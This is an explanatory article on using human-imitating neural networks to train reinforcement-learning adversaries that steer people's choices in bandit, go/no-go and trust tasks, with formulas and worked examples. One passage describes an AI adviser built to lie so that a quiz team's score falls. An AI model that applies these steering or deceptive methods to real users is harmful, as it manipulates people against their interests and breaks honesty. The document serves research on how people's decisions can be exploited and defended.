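# Using human-imitating models to find exploitable vulnerabilities in human decision-making

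## What is an exploitable weakness in human decisions, and why search for it with a model?

Adversarial testing of human decision-making is a method for finding how someone could steer another person's choices. Researchers first train a model on records of real decisions until it chooses much as people do. They then train a second system, the adversary, which learns by trial and error how to push the model's choices toward a target behaviour. Finally, they test the adversary on people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, PNAS, 2020) introduced the method and applied it to three laboratory tasks.

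*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes the simplest of these tasks. A person chooses between two options, say left and right, 100 times. Before each choice, a hidden designer decides whether each option will pay; both may, or neither. The person sees whether the option they picked paid, usually a cent, but learns nothing about the other one. The designer wants the person to choose one of the options, the target action, as often as possible. Success is measured by the bias, which is the percentage of trials on which the person picks the target action. A bias of 50% means no steering.

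Over the 100 trials, the designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. Without this constraint, the designer could reward left every time and right never, and the result would show only that people prefer the option that pays. With equal totals, nobody has a reason to prefer either side overall, so the designer can influence choices only through the timing of the rewards. There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place them.

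Some of those placements are much better than others. Suppose the designer puts all of left's rewards at the start and all of right's at the end. A person who gets rewards from left early on will tend to stay there, and may still be there when right's rewards come up. Dan and Loewenstein suggest that a designer who knew about the primacy effect, the outsized weight of first impressions, might use this placement.

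An exploitable weakness is a regularity in how people choose that lets a designer steer their behaviour within a budget constraint. Without one, steering fails, since a person who flipped a coin on every trial would choose each of two options half the time on average, whatever the designer did. The regularity can still be sensible. When people see only half the outcomes, it is reasonable to favour the option that has been rewarded so far, and the designer uses this tendency to steer them. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the traits their adversaries exploit are generalised versions of known cognitive biases, but they leave working out the correspondence to future research.

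### Being steered and being harmed

Preferring one of two equally rewarded options does not by itself reduce a person's rewards. Someone who ignores the feedback and picks left at random on a fixed share of trials can expect 25 rewards whether that share is 50%, 70% or 100%. But a steered person may miss extra rewards they could have found by exploring. If the two options never give a reward on the same trial, someone who knew the schedule could collect 50.

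Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, analysed more than 3,000 people who played this task under competing reward schedules. The team's hand-written program steered people most strongly. It rewarded the target action in a regular rhythm and stopped the rhythm when the person strayed. Its players chose the target action about 70% of the time and earned roughly 25 rewards, no better than chance. Within that group, people who split their choices fairly evenly averaged 28 rewards, while the rest averaged 24.6.

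That is a difference of three or four cents, and it is a correlation. Nobody assigned people to be open-minded, and those who kept exploring could find the rewards that the program had pushed into the last trials. I think it is more informative that even the lopsided choosers averaged 28.6 cents under the other schedules.

The program often placed the other option's reward on the same trial as the target's. A person can collect only one of the two, which presumably explains part of the gap.

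Exploiting a weakness can also do harm beyond lost money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of chatbots, separates two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to get around a person's capacity to reason. Outcome harm requires that the attempt work and that the change go against the person's interests. The EU's AI Act focuses more on outcomes. Its Article 5 prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities only where this causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm", so the loss of a few cents would be unlikely to qualify.

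The two-option task fits this scheme awkwardly. The designer does not lie, since every reward shown is real. But the steering works because the person does not know that anyone is arranging the rewards. The designer's aim also does not have to be selfish. In a money-sharing game, Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary (the technical term, whatever the aim) to earn as much as possible and another to leave both players with equal earnings.

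### How a simple learner can be steered

To exploit a regularity, a designer needs some account of how people learn from rewards. The usual starting point is reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and shifts toward those that earn rewards. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, illustrate it with two slot machines, one paying on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. A player who doesn't know these odds tries both machines and gradually favours the second. The term covers both models of human learning and methods for training machines. The adversary also learns this way, and it is rewarded when the other side picks the target action.

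Q-learning is a particular version of the idea. The learner keeps a running value, Q, for each option and corrects it after each result:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The reward is 1 or 0, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the value. With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, a reward for choosing left raises left's value to 0.5. If the next left choice goes unrewarded, the value drops to 0.25, and another reward raises it to 0.625. Right stays at 0 throughout because the learner has not tried it. The hidden designer can exploit this by assigning rewards to an option on trials when the learner picks the other one. Those rewards count against the budget of 25 but don't change the learner's values.

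The values still have to become choices. A learner that always took the higher value would never try anything else, and people are not so consistent. The softmax rule turns values into probabilities:

P(left) = exp(β × Q_left) / [exp(β × Q_left) + exp(β × Q_right)]

β sets how strongly the values affect the choice. If left has a value of 0.625, right has a value of 0 and β = 2, the learner picks left about 78% of the time. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at β = 10 it picks left on more than 99% of trials.

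### From altered pictures to engineered choices

The idea of attacking a learner through its inputs came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network mislabel it. The changes were barely visible, but a well-known network labelled several of the altered pictures "ostrich" after recognising the originals correctly. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and theorists still study them, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

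Some of the altered pictures, though far from all, also fooled other networks, which matters more for human choice. On handwritten digits, alterations that made one network misread every image made a smaller network misread 20.3% of them. Stronger random noise caused the smaller network no errors. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used this transfer to attack a system by training a substitute for it, finding inputs that fool the substitute, and using them on the original system. With only 800 queries to each, the attack produced error rates of 96.19% on a commercial classifier from Amazon and 88.94% on one from Google.

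Pictures altered to fool a model can also influence people, to a limited extent. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that images altered to fool networks also shifted the answers of people who had little time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. People saw two altered versions of the same picture and were asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Their choices matched the networks' more often than chance, but only by about three to seven percentage points. A cap on how much any pixel could change limited the manipulation, as the 25-reward rule does in the two-option task.

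Efforts to influence human decisions developed separately, in behavioural economics. Richard Thaler's term "choice architecture" means arranging a decision to nudge people toward one option without changing what the options are worth. A familiar example is making organ donation the default. The evidence for nudges in general has since weakened. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges was close to zero after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

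Dan and Loewenstein had a different complaint, that the principles behind nudging are qualitative. Under psychology's Law of Effect, for example, rewarded actions tend to recur, but the law gives no quantities. They describe a seminar with a different guest lecturer each week, some known to be more interesting than others. The Law of Effect is not precise enough to determine which weeks the good lecturers should speak to get the highest attendance over the year. A model that predicts the chance of each choice from everything that came before can at least be used to compare the possible timetables. Dan and Loewenstein named this approach choice engineering and announced a competition to test it against intuition.

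### Why practise on a model?

Choice engineering depends on an accurate model of the chooser. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a schedule optimised for the wrong model steered choices less than a simple rule of thumb did. Q-learning is in some respects the wrong model of people. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had 101 people press one of two buttons for chocolates or crackers. Healthy participants and those with depression were less likely to repeat a press right after it had earned a reward. Standard Q-learning predicts the reverse, because a reward always raises the value of the action that earned it.

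The team's alternative was a recurrent neural network, which carries a short list of numbers, its internal state, from one trial to the next. It updates these numbers with the latest choice and reward, then converts them into a probability for each option. Consider someone who presses left, right, left, right regardless of reward. A model that stores only two running values of reward has no record of which button came last. A recurrent network can learn from the data to keep that record. In the button-pressing study, the network reproduced the switching after rewards and predicted people's choices better than the rival models. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, have also questioned whether a handful of running values can both sum up past rewards and drive the next choice.

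Dezfouli and colleagues rule out training the adversary directly on people because people respond slowly and the adversary needs too many trials. For the two-option task, they tried 18 combinations of training settings, running each for up to 900,000 steps. If every step took one real choice, a run of that length would require 9,000 people making 100 choices each. A model can simulate those choices, and training it only requires data from people doing the ordinary task. The same model can then be used to train adversaries with quite different aims.

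One reason to build such an adversary is defensive. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, said the research would help people detect and avoid patterns open to misuse. Another reason is scientific, and the PNAS paper has a motto for it, "What I cannot efficiently break, I cannot understand." Using a model to change what people do is a harder test than fitting it to old data, which it may fit for the wrong reasons.

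The method has three steps: imitate, attack and test. First, researchers train a recurrent network, called the learner model, to predict each person's next choice from that person's history. They then freeze the learner model and train the adversary against it. The adversary assigns rewards within the budget and receives its own reward whenever the learner model picks the target action. Finally, the researchers test the adversary on new people. This test is necessary because the learner model was trained on people whom no adversary was steering, and the adversary may succeed by creating runs of rewards that those people rarely met. The model's predictions for such runs are partly guesswork, so a weakness found there may exist only in the model.

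## How is a model trained to imitate human choices?

The learner model in the PNAS study is a recurrent network that assigns a probability to each possible action before every choice. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

On each trial, the model receives the person's last action, the reward it earned, and the current observation, which is what the task now shows. The two-option task shows the same two squares every time, so only the last action and its reward are informative. The observation matters more in the second task, go/no-go, where the person sees one of two shapes, such as an orange circle or a blue triangle, and has to press the space bar for one and hold back for the other. In the third, the trust task, the person is an investor who gets 20 units in each of ten rounds and decides how much to give a partner. The experimenter triples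 that amount, and the partner chooses how much of it to return. Dezfouli and colleagues sorted the possible investments into five ranges, so the model has to predict only five probabilities, one for each range.

The network's internal state has one number for each cell. The cells are gated recurrent units, a standard design in which learned switches, called gates, control how much of the old state survives each trial. For a single cell, the update is:

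new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

The network computes the candidate, a value between −1 and 1, from the new inputs and the old state. A second gate controls how much the old state counts in that computation. The gate z ranges from 0, where the trial leaves the old state unchanged, to 1, where the candidate replaces it completely.

This update closely resembles Q-learning, whose rule can also be written as (1 − α) × old Q + α × reward. But α is fixed, while the network recalculates z on every trial. If people react strongly to a reward after several trials without one, but hardly at all to the fifth reward in a row, the network can learn to do the same. The candidate doesn't have to track reward either, so one cell might store which button was pressed last. A softmax layer then converts the state into choice probabilities, using weighted sums of the cells where Q-learning uses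 β × Q.

### Scoring the predictions

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. Here it is the sum, over all people and all their trials, of

−log(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 if the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.8. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 1.61 at a probability of 0.2.

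Suppose someone picks left, left, right, left, and the model gave left a probability of 0.8 on the first three trials and 0.5 on the last. The log losses are 0.22, 0.22, 1.61 and 0.69, which add up to about 2.75. A model that always answered 0.5 would total 2.77. The confident mistake on the third trial cancels nearly all the gain from the two good predictions before it. The more familiar percentage of correct predictions would not show this, because it treats a prediction at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99.

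The network starts with arbitrary weights. The training program computes the loss, works out which way to move each weight to reduce it, moves them all slightly and repeats. The PNAS study used Adam, a common method for choosing the size of these steps. During training, the network receives the person's real history, never its own guesses. A low loss therefore shows that the network predicts accurately, but doesn't guarantee that it will behave like a person when it runs on its own.

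The loss rewards the model for matching people's choices, not for winning. If people miss an obvious pattern or abandon a good option too early, the model lowers its loss by doing the same. The model needs to reproduce these faults because the adversary is trained against it.

### Why the networks were tiny

A network that trains for too long starts to fit chance patterns in its data, such as one person's streak of left choices. The researchers detect this with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. The loss on the test set typically falls and then rises. Early stopping ends training near the low point.

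Dezfouli and colleagues tried networks of 3, 5, 8 and 10 cells. They picked the size and training length that did best in cross-validation, then trained a final model on all the data with those settings. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, list the results:

| Task | People | Choices per person | Cells | Training steps |
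|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option | 484 | 100 | 10 | 1,100 |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 350 | 8 | 11,600 |
| Trust | 232 | 10 | 3 | 700 |

The trust task supplied only 2,320 choices in total, against about 270,000 for go/no-go, so it is no surprise that three cells were enough.

All these people played without an adversary. The two-option data came from an experiment Dan and Loewenstein had already published, and the team recruited the other players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In go/no-go, the shape that meant holding back appeared at random on about one trial in ten. In the trust task, the partner returned random shares.

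The go/no-go model learned only from people who made fewer than 32 errors. The team applied the same cut-off to the people who later faced the adversary, which keeps the comparison fair. Because of the cut-off, the model imitates fairly careful players, so the results may not hold for careless ones.

An adversary can push the learner model into situations that the training data hardly cover, a problem known as covariate shift. Cross-validation can't detect this problem, because the test data come from the same undisturbed play as the training data. Dezfouli and colleagues set the ten-cell limit partly to reduce this risk, reasoning that a less flexible model is less likely to go wrong where data are missing. That is plausible, but they didn't try larger networks, so we can't tell from the study how much the limit helped. In the two-option task, cross-validation chose the largest size allowed,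 so a bigger network might have predicted ordinary play even better.

### What a network picks up that formulas miss

The training method came from the 2019 button-pressing study, in which Dezfouli and colleagues tested 34 healthy people, 34 with depression and 33 with bipolar disorder. Each person played 12 blocks of 40 seconds. In every block, one button gave a reward on 25%, 12.5% or 8% of presses and the other on 5%, and the better button varied from block to block. People pressed at their own pace, on average more than 100 times a block, giving over 1,000 choices per person.

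The team trained one network for each group, using a close relative of the gated recurrent unit called long short-term memory. It had four rivals:

- standard Q-learning, with two adjustable parameters
- Q-learning with an added tendency to repeat or avoid the last press
- a generalised Q-learning, with 12 parameters, that tracked two values for each button at different speeds and two records of how often the person had pressed it
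- a logistic regression, which weighed up the last 18 presses and rewards.

The ten-cell network had 580 parameters, so a good fit to the training data was only weak evidence that it could predict other people's choices. To test this, the team left out one person at a time, trained the network on the rest of the group, and used it to predict the choices of the person left out.

In all three groups, the network predicted people's choices better than the best rival, the regression. Its average loss per choice was lower by 0.07 for healthy people, 0.11 for those with depression and 0.13 for those with bipolar disorder. That is roughly the difference between giving the real choice a probability of 60% and giving it 64% to 68%.

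The tendency to switch after a reward explains only part of this. Standard Q-learning can't produce that tendency, but the generalised version and the regression can. They could also reproduce the way a new reward prompted less switching the more rewards the button had already given, which is how people could often switch after a reward and still choose the better button most of the time.

The formulas missed patterns in how long people stayed on one button before switching. Healthy people grew more likely to switch the longer they had stayed on a button. People with bipolar disorder, and to some extent those with depression, tended to follow a short run on one button with a similarly short run on the other. Single presses made up about 17% of runs in the healthy group, 37% in the depression group and 45% in the bipolar group.

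The team tested whether the networks had learned this by feeding them six right presses followed by left, right, left, and then letting them continue alone. The networks for the two patient groups kept alternating, while the healthy group's network did not. The regression and the generalised Q-learning model could produce some single-press alternation but not longer rhythms, even when the team gave the Q-learning model ten values per button and 140 parameters.

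A designer trying to steer someone who alternates between options can keep them from finding unwanted rewards by placing each one on the option they are about to skip. An adversary can learn to do this only if the model it trains against also alternates.

The team chose the network's size and training length using the same people on whom it then reported the results, which makes the network look more accurate than it is, although settings taken from the other two groups gave similar accuracy. The network's better predictions barely improved diagnosis. It assigned 52% of people to the right group, compared with 50% for generalised Q-learning and about 33% for guessing.

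Because one network models a whole group, it may use a person's early trials to infer what kind of person is choosing and adjust its later predictions. The person's own decisions involve no such inference. This mismatch is a drawback for a psychologist who wants to know how people choose, but mostly an advantage for anyone who wants to steer their choices.

### Which imitator should an adversary practise on?

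*mini-psych-agent* (2026) still used the basic method, training a separate gated network for each of a range of psychological tasks. On the 23 tasks with distinct options, the networks beat random guessing by about 38 percentage points on average, though random guessing is easy to beat. Researchers can now also use several other kinds of imitator, including language models such as Centaur that learn from human choices.

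To compare models of human choice, Eckstein and colleagues had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payouts drifted between 1 and 100 points. They trained each model on the choices of 690 of these people and tested it on those of 86 others. The best hand-written model, a Q-learner with six parameters, predicted 60.6% of choices correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. An ordinary recurrent neural network predicted 68.3%.

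To find out where the gap came from, the team built hybrids that keep the layout of the hand-written model but replace parts of it with small networks. The first hybrid could learn any formula for updating a value from the latest reward. It learned nearly the original formula and scored 60.8%, practically no improvement. The second could also use the values of the other options, and reached 65.4%. The third had separate memories for past rewards and past actions, and matched the unrestricted network at 68.3%. Q-learning's update formula was adequate for this task, but its memory held too little information.

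The hand-written model is less accurate, and it also gets one pattern in human choices backwards. For the same latest payout, people were more likely to stay with an option if the payout before it had been smaller, as though they expected the rise to continue. In simulation, the hand-written model did the reverse, because it chooses by a running average, which a larger earlier payout raises. For example, after an option pays 50 points, the model would be more likely to choose it again if the payout on the trial before had been 70 than if it had been 30, while people would show the opposite tendency.

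A neural network's advantage depends on having enough data. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, illustrate this with contests to predict which of two gambles people will choose. With 90 pairs to learn from, models written by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With about 10,000, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, though a model built from a mixture of those theories reached that level of performance with much less data.

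*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted a separate network to each individual's choices in reward-learning tasks. In monkeys, rats and mice, networks with one to four units predicted choices about as well as larger networks and outperformed more than 30 hand-written models. But the networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal to overtake those models, and human experiments rarely collect that many.

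The team solved this by training a large network on everyone's data, then training a tiny one for each individual to match the large network's probabilities. A probability of 0.7 carries more information than a single left or right choice, and the method cut the number of trials needed in one task from 3,000 to 350. For people, who did 150 to 200 trials each, the best tiny networks had 5 to 20 cells. The PNAS study's network was within that range, with ten cells, but it was a single network for everybody.

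Very small networks are also easier to interpret. In a two-cell network fitted to one monkey, Ji-An and colleagues could plot how every outcome changed the network's state. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted toward the value of the other option, whereas in standard models it fades to zero. Adding this rule to a hand-written model made it perform almost as well as the network.

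On some tasks, neural networks predict human choices about as well as a simpler model does. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of network with a logistic regression on data from 1,392 people. In each game, people made four required plays on two slot machines, then had either one free choice (short games) or six (long games). On the first free choice, networks trained on everyone's pooled data averaged 81.1% accuracy in the short games and 73.1% in the long ones, compared with 80.7% and 73.2% for the regression. The networks' accuracy rose to 81.9% and 75.9% when their input also identified the player. Their memory probably helped so little because four required plays are a very short history.

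No network closed the gap in prediction accuracy between short and long games. Luo and colleagues conclude that people who have time to explore do so partly at random. An imitator can at best predict the correct probability of each choice for the random part of their behaviour.

Other researchers have a computer search for the formula. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, asked people to inspect 100 phones from a factory and to state, after each one, the probability that the next would work. In the first study, with 455 people, the search produced this rule, where Q is the stated probability and the reward is 1 for a working phone:

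change in Q = 0.11 × reward − 0.24 × Q²

The equation's two terms cancel when the estimate, Q, is about 0.68, so even an unbroken run of working phones should not push it beyond 68%. At Q = 0.8, one more working phone should lower the estimate by about 0.04, and people whose estimates were above 0.68 did tend to lower them after good news. Careless answers could add to this effect, since an unusually high answer tends to be followed by a lower one. A designer with a limited budget could use the equation to find the point where further rewards stop raising expectations.

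The rule explained only about 20% of the variation in how people changed their estimates, compared with 14% for the standard linear rule. It also required people to report their expectations on every trial, which they seldom do in choice experiments. To apply the rule to nine published datasets, LaFollette and colleagues had to build it into existing models of choice by hand. It improved the predictions for eight of the datasets.

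A search can also produce whole programs that predict human choices. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to improve their score. The data came from 411 people who played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. The best programs predicted people's moves about as well as a gated recurrent network, and better than a hand-written model from game theory. One simple program did nearly as well. It stored a value for each move, based on both players' previous moves, and counted the opponent's past moves.

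Models that combine a psychological theory with a neural network can bring the method closer to real manipulation, such as phishing. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (Chen, Chirra and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 297 people who each judged whether 60 emails were phishing attempts. It starts from a theory that people decide by recalling similar past cases, and replaces the theory's fixed formula for recall with a small neural network. The hybrid model imitated people better than the formula did, and its weights still show which earlier emails influenced a judgement.

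| Imitator | What habits it can copy | Data it needs | How readable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written model | Those its author thought of | Least | High |
| Small recurrent network | Almost any that the data show | Hundreds to thousands of choices per person, or many people pooled | Low, but better with one or two cells |
| Discovered equation or program | Those the search can build from its parts | Hundreds of people in the studies above | High |
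| Hybrid | Many, within a fixed layout | Often less than an unconstrained network | Medium |

The first column matters most for training an adversary. The adversary learns from the model's responses, so it can't find a weakness that comes from a habit the model lacks. It doesn't need a readable equation. Readability matters afterwards, when researchers want to know why an attack worked and whether it depends on something people really do.

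Better prediction of ordinary play is not enough to decide between models, however. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that automated searches can find quite different programs whose behaviour nobody can tell apart. Two such programs may make the same predictions for every schedule people have played so far, but different ones for a schedule an adversary invents.

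## How is an adversary trained against the imitating model?

An adversary learns by playing the task against the learner model many thousands of times. It has to account for later trials as well as the next one, because each reward it assigns uses up part of the budget and may affect the learner model's choices for many trials.

Computer scientists call this a sequential decision problem. They describe it by its state (what the decision-maker knows), its actions (what it can do) and its reward (what it tries to collect). Dezfouli and colleagues set these up separately for each task:

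| Task | State | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option | Learner model's internal state and choice probabilities, trial number, rewards assigned so far to each option | Make left pay, right pay, both or neither | Earned each time the learner model picks the target action |
| Go/no-go | Trial number, number of go and no-go shapes shown so far | Show a go or a no-go shape | Earned when the learner model makes an error |
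| Trust, selfish adversary | Learner model's internal state and choice probabilities, its latest investment, round number | Return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | The adversary's own earnings in each round |
| Trust, fair adversary | Same as above | Same as above | Zero until the last round, then minus the gap between the two players' total earnings |

The adversary's reward is only a training score, so it is easier to think of it as points, separate from the cents that players collect.

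The game so far affects the learner model's next choice only through the model's internal state. In the two-option task, ten numbers therefore give the adversary everything about the past that affects the model's behaviour. Game-playing programs rarely get such a neat summary. A single frame of a video game may not show which way a ball is moving, for example, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their networks the last four frames.

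The learner model's internal state doesn't show how much of the budget is left, because the model never receives information about rewards on the option it didn't choose. The adversary needs the trial number and the running totals to work that out. The choice probabilities add no new information, but the team supplied them to speed up training.

### Playing against a frozen model

The learner model's weights are frozen, but its internal state changes after every trial, so it still reacts to rewards within a game. Like a person who plays only once, it can't learn from one game to the next that an adversary is exploiting it.

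Freezing the model also simplifies the problem. If both sides learned, each would face an opponent that kept changing. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that fixing one player turns a two-player game into a single-player one, with the fixed player as part of the environment.

"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes experiments that trained adversaries against frozen networks controlling simulated robots. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The trained blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It won by lying in positions that made the runner's network act badly. When the runner couldn't see the blocker's position, the runner won 99% of games. An adversary can therefore become very good at beating one particular network without learning to play the game well.

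### Keeping to the budget

The adversary doesn't have to learn the 25-reward rule, because the task enforces it. Once an option has 25 rewards, the task ignores any more that the adversary tries to assign to it. Once the number of rewards an option still needs equals the number of trials left, the task assigns it a reward on every remaining trial. For example, an option with only 15 rewards after 90 trials gets one on each of the last ten.

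Even an untrained adversary that assigns rewards at random therefore produces a legal schedule. It still has to learn when to assign rewards, because any it holds back too long are assigned in a block at the end.

In the go/no-go task, exactly 35 of the 350 shapes must be no-go shapes, and the adversary controls only when they appear. The trust task has no comparable quota, so the adversary can return anything from none to all of the money it receives.

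### A three-trial example

A game of three trials is short enough to work out by hand. In this example, the learner is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a softmax sensitivity, β, of 3. Both values start at zero, and each option must carry exactly one reward. Researchers use the Q-learning update and the softmax rule to describe both people, as in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, and language models, as in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026).

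Say the adversary rewards the target on trial 1 and the other option on trial 3.

**Trial 1.** Both values are 0, so the learner picks the target with a probability of 50%.

If the learner picked the target on trial 1, it got the reward and now values the target at 0.5. The chance that it picks the target again on trial 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × 0.5)), or 81.8%. If it picked the other option, it got nothing, so both values are still 0 and the chance is 50%. These cases are equally likely, so the average chance is 65.9%.

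**Trial 3.** Neither option paid on trial 2, so three situations are possible:

- The learner picked the target twice (40.9% of games). The second, unrewarded choice halved the target's value to 0.25, and the chance of picking it is now 67.9%.
- It picked the target and then the other option (9.1% of games). The target's value is still 0.5, so the chance is 81.8%.
- It started with the other option (50% of games). It has never had a reward, so the chance is 50%.

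The average chance, weighted by how often each one occurs, is 60.2%. Over the whole game, the target's share is (50 + 65.9 + 60.2) / 3, or about 58.7%.

The same arithmetic works for other schedules:

| Target pays on | Other option pays on | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | Trial 3 | 50% | 65.9% | 60.2% | 58.7% |
| Trial 2 | Trial 3 | 50% | 50% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
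| Trial 1 | Trial 2 | 50% | 65.9% | 49.4% | 55.1% |
| Trial 1 | Trial 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When both options give a reward on trial 1, the learner tends to stay with whichever it tried first, which is equally likely to be either one. The best schedule puts the other option's reward on the last trial, where it can't influence any later choice.

The example also shows why the adversary has to look ahead. On trial 1, the learner chooses before it has seen any reward, so all four possible allocations earn the adversary half a point on average, and differences between them appear only on later trials.

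### Deep Q-learning

A 100-trial game has too many branches to list, and the learner model's ten internal numbers rarely take exactly the same values twice, so the adversary has to estimate how good each allocation is by generalising from similar situations. For the two-option and trust tasks, Dezfouli and colleagues used deep Q-learning, the method earlier used to train agents to play Atari games.

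It applies the Q-learning idea with a neural network in place of the running values. The adversary's Q-values don't estimate payouts, however. Each one estimates how many points the adversary will collect by the end of the game if it makes a particular allocation now and the best ones afterwards. After every trial, the training program works out a corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = points earned now + γ × highest Q-value on the next trial

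It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the old Q-value and the corrected estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later points count, and can be 1 in a game with a fixed end.

In the three-trial game with γ = 1, suppose an adversary that has already learned the later trials rewards only the target on trial 1. If the learner picks the target, the adversary earns 1 point, and its expected earnings on the later trials are 0.818 + 0.704, so the corrected estimate is 2.52. If the learner picks the other option, the adversary earns nothing on trial 1 and its expected later earnings are 0.5 + 0.5, so the estimate is 1. The two cases are equally common, so the value that minimizes the squared error is their average, 1.76. The same calculation gives 1.5 for rewarding both options on trial 1. Rewarding only the target therefore has the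 higher estimated value, although neither allocation earns more on trial 1 itself.

The corrected estimate is partly a guess, since the Q-value for the next trial comes from the network that the program is still training. The last trial has no next trial, so its corrected estimate is just the points earned. Accurate estimates then spread backward from the last trial to earlier ones. The fair adversary in the trust task depends entirely on this backward spread, because it scores nothing until the tenth round.

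The method's replay memory and deliberate randomness also come from the Atari work. The program stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because successive trials are too alike to learn from well in order. This also lets it use each step many times. In the PNAS study, the memory held 200,000 or 400,000 steps. The adversary made a random choice on 1%, 10% or 20% of trials, depending on the setting, to discover allocations it would otherwise never try.

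For the two-option task, the team trained an adversary with each of 18 combinations of settings and saved it at nine points in training, which gave 162 candidates. It ran each candidate through 2,000 simulated games and kept the one with the highest average bias. Since the learner model made all the choices in those games, this procedure would also favour a candidate that exploited a quirk of the model that people don't share.

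An adversary with a model of its target can also plan ahead without learning Q-values. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, built an AI adviser that tries to lower a quiz team's score. Its state is a record of who has answered correctly, and in each round it chooses only whether to give a right or a wrong answer. A model fitted to earlier teams predicts how much trust each answer will gain or lose. The adviser could simulate the game to the end when this was a simple psychological model, but looked only five rounds ahead when it was a neural network, because looking further took too much computation. Planning this way works for 15 rounds with two choices in each, but would be much harder for 100 trials with four.

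### Advantage actor-critic

Dezfouli and colleagues switched to a different algorithm for the go/no-go task because it is long, at 350 trials. In basic Q-learning, a point directly changes only the estimate for the step that earned it, so a late success can take many updates to affect the estimates for the early decisions that led to it. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem and several methods, including advantage actor-critic, that pass points back over a number of steps at once.

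It uses two networks. The actor gives the probability of each possible choice, here whether the next shape is go or no-go. The critic estimates V, the number of points still to come from the current state. After a few trials, the program compares what happened with what the critic expected:

advantage = points over the next k trials + V(state after k trials) − V(state now)

It then changes the actor's weights in proportion to

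advantage × gradient of log(probability the actor gave to its choice)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes that choice more likely. So a positive advantage raises the choice's probability in similar situations, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose that at trial 200 the critic predicts 6 more errors by the end of the task. The actor shows a no-go shape, after which the critic predicts 5.7 more. If the learner model wrongly presses the space bar, the advantage is 1 + 5.7 − 6 = 0.7, and no-go shapes become more likely at that point. If the model correctly doesn't press, the advantage is 0 + 5.7 − 6 = −0.3, and they become less likely. The increases and decreases balance when the learner model makes this mistake 30% of the time. At points in the task where it errs more often, the adversary learns to use more of its no-go shapes.

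An actor may settle too early on the first decent sequence it finds, so the training program adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the actor's probabilities are. Dezfouli and colleagues tried bonus weights of 0.01 and 0.5, and 0.01 produced more errors in simulated games.

Deep Q-learning can reuse steps from much earlier in training, when the adversary played differently, but actor-critic learns from games that the current actor has just played, so it constantly needs new ones. Generating them with a simulated player takes only computing time.

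### Reacting to choices or ignoring them

The two-option and trust adversaries are closed-loop, meaning they react to the other player's choices during the game. The go/no-go adversary is open-loop. Its only inputs are the trial number and how many shapes of each type it has shown, so it cannot adjust to a player's errors. During training, it learned from the learner model's errors, but only which sequences work on average. Its output is a probability, so two people can get different sequences, but only by chance.

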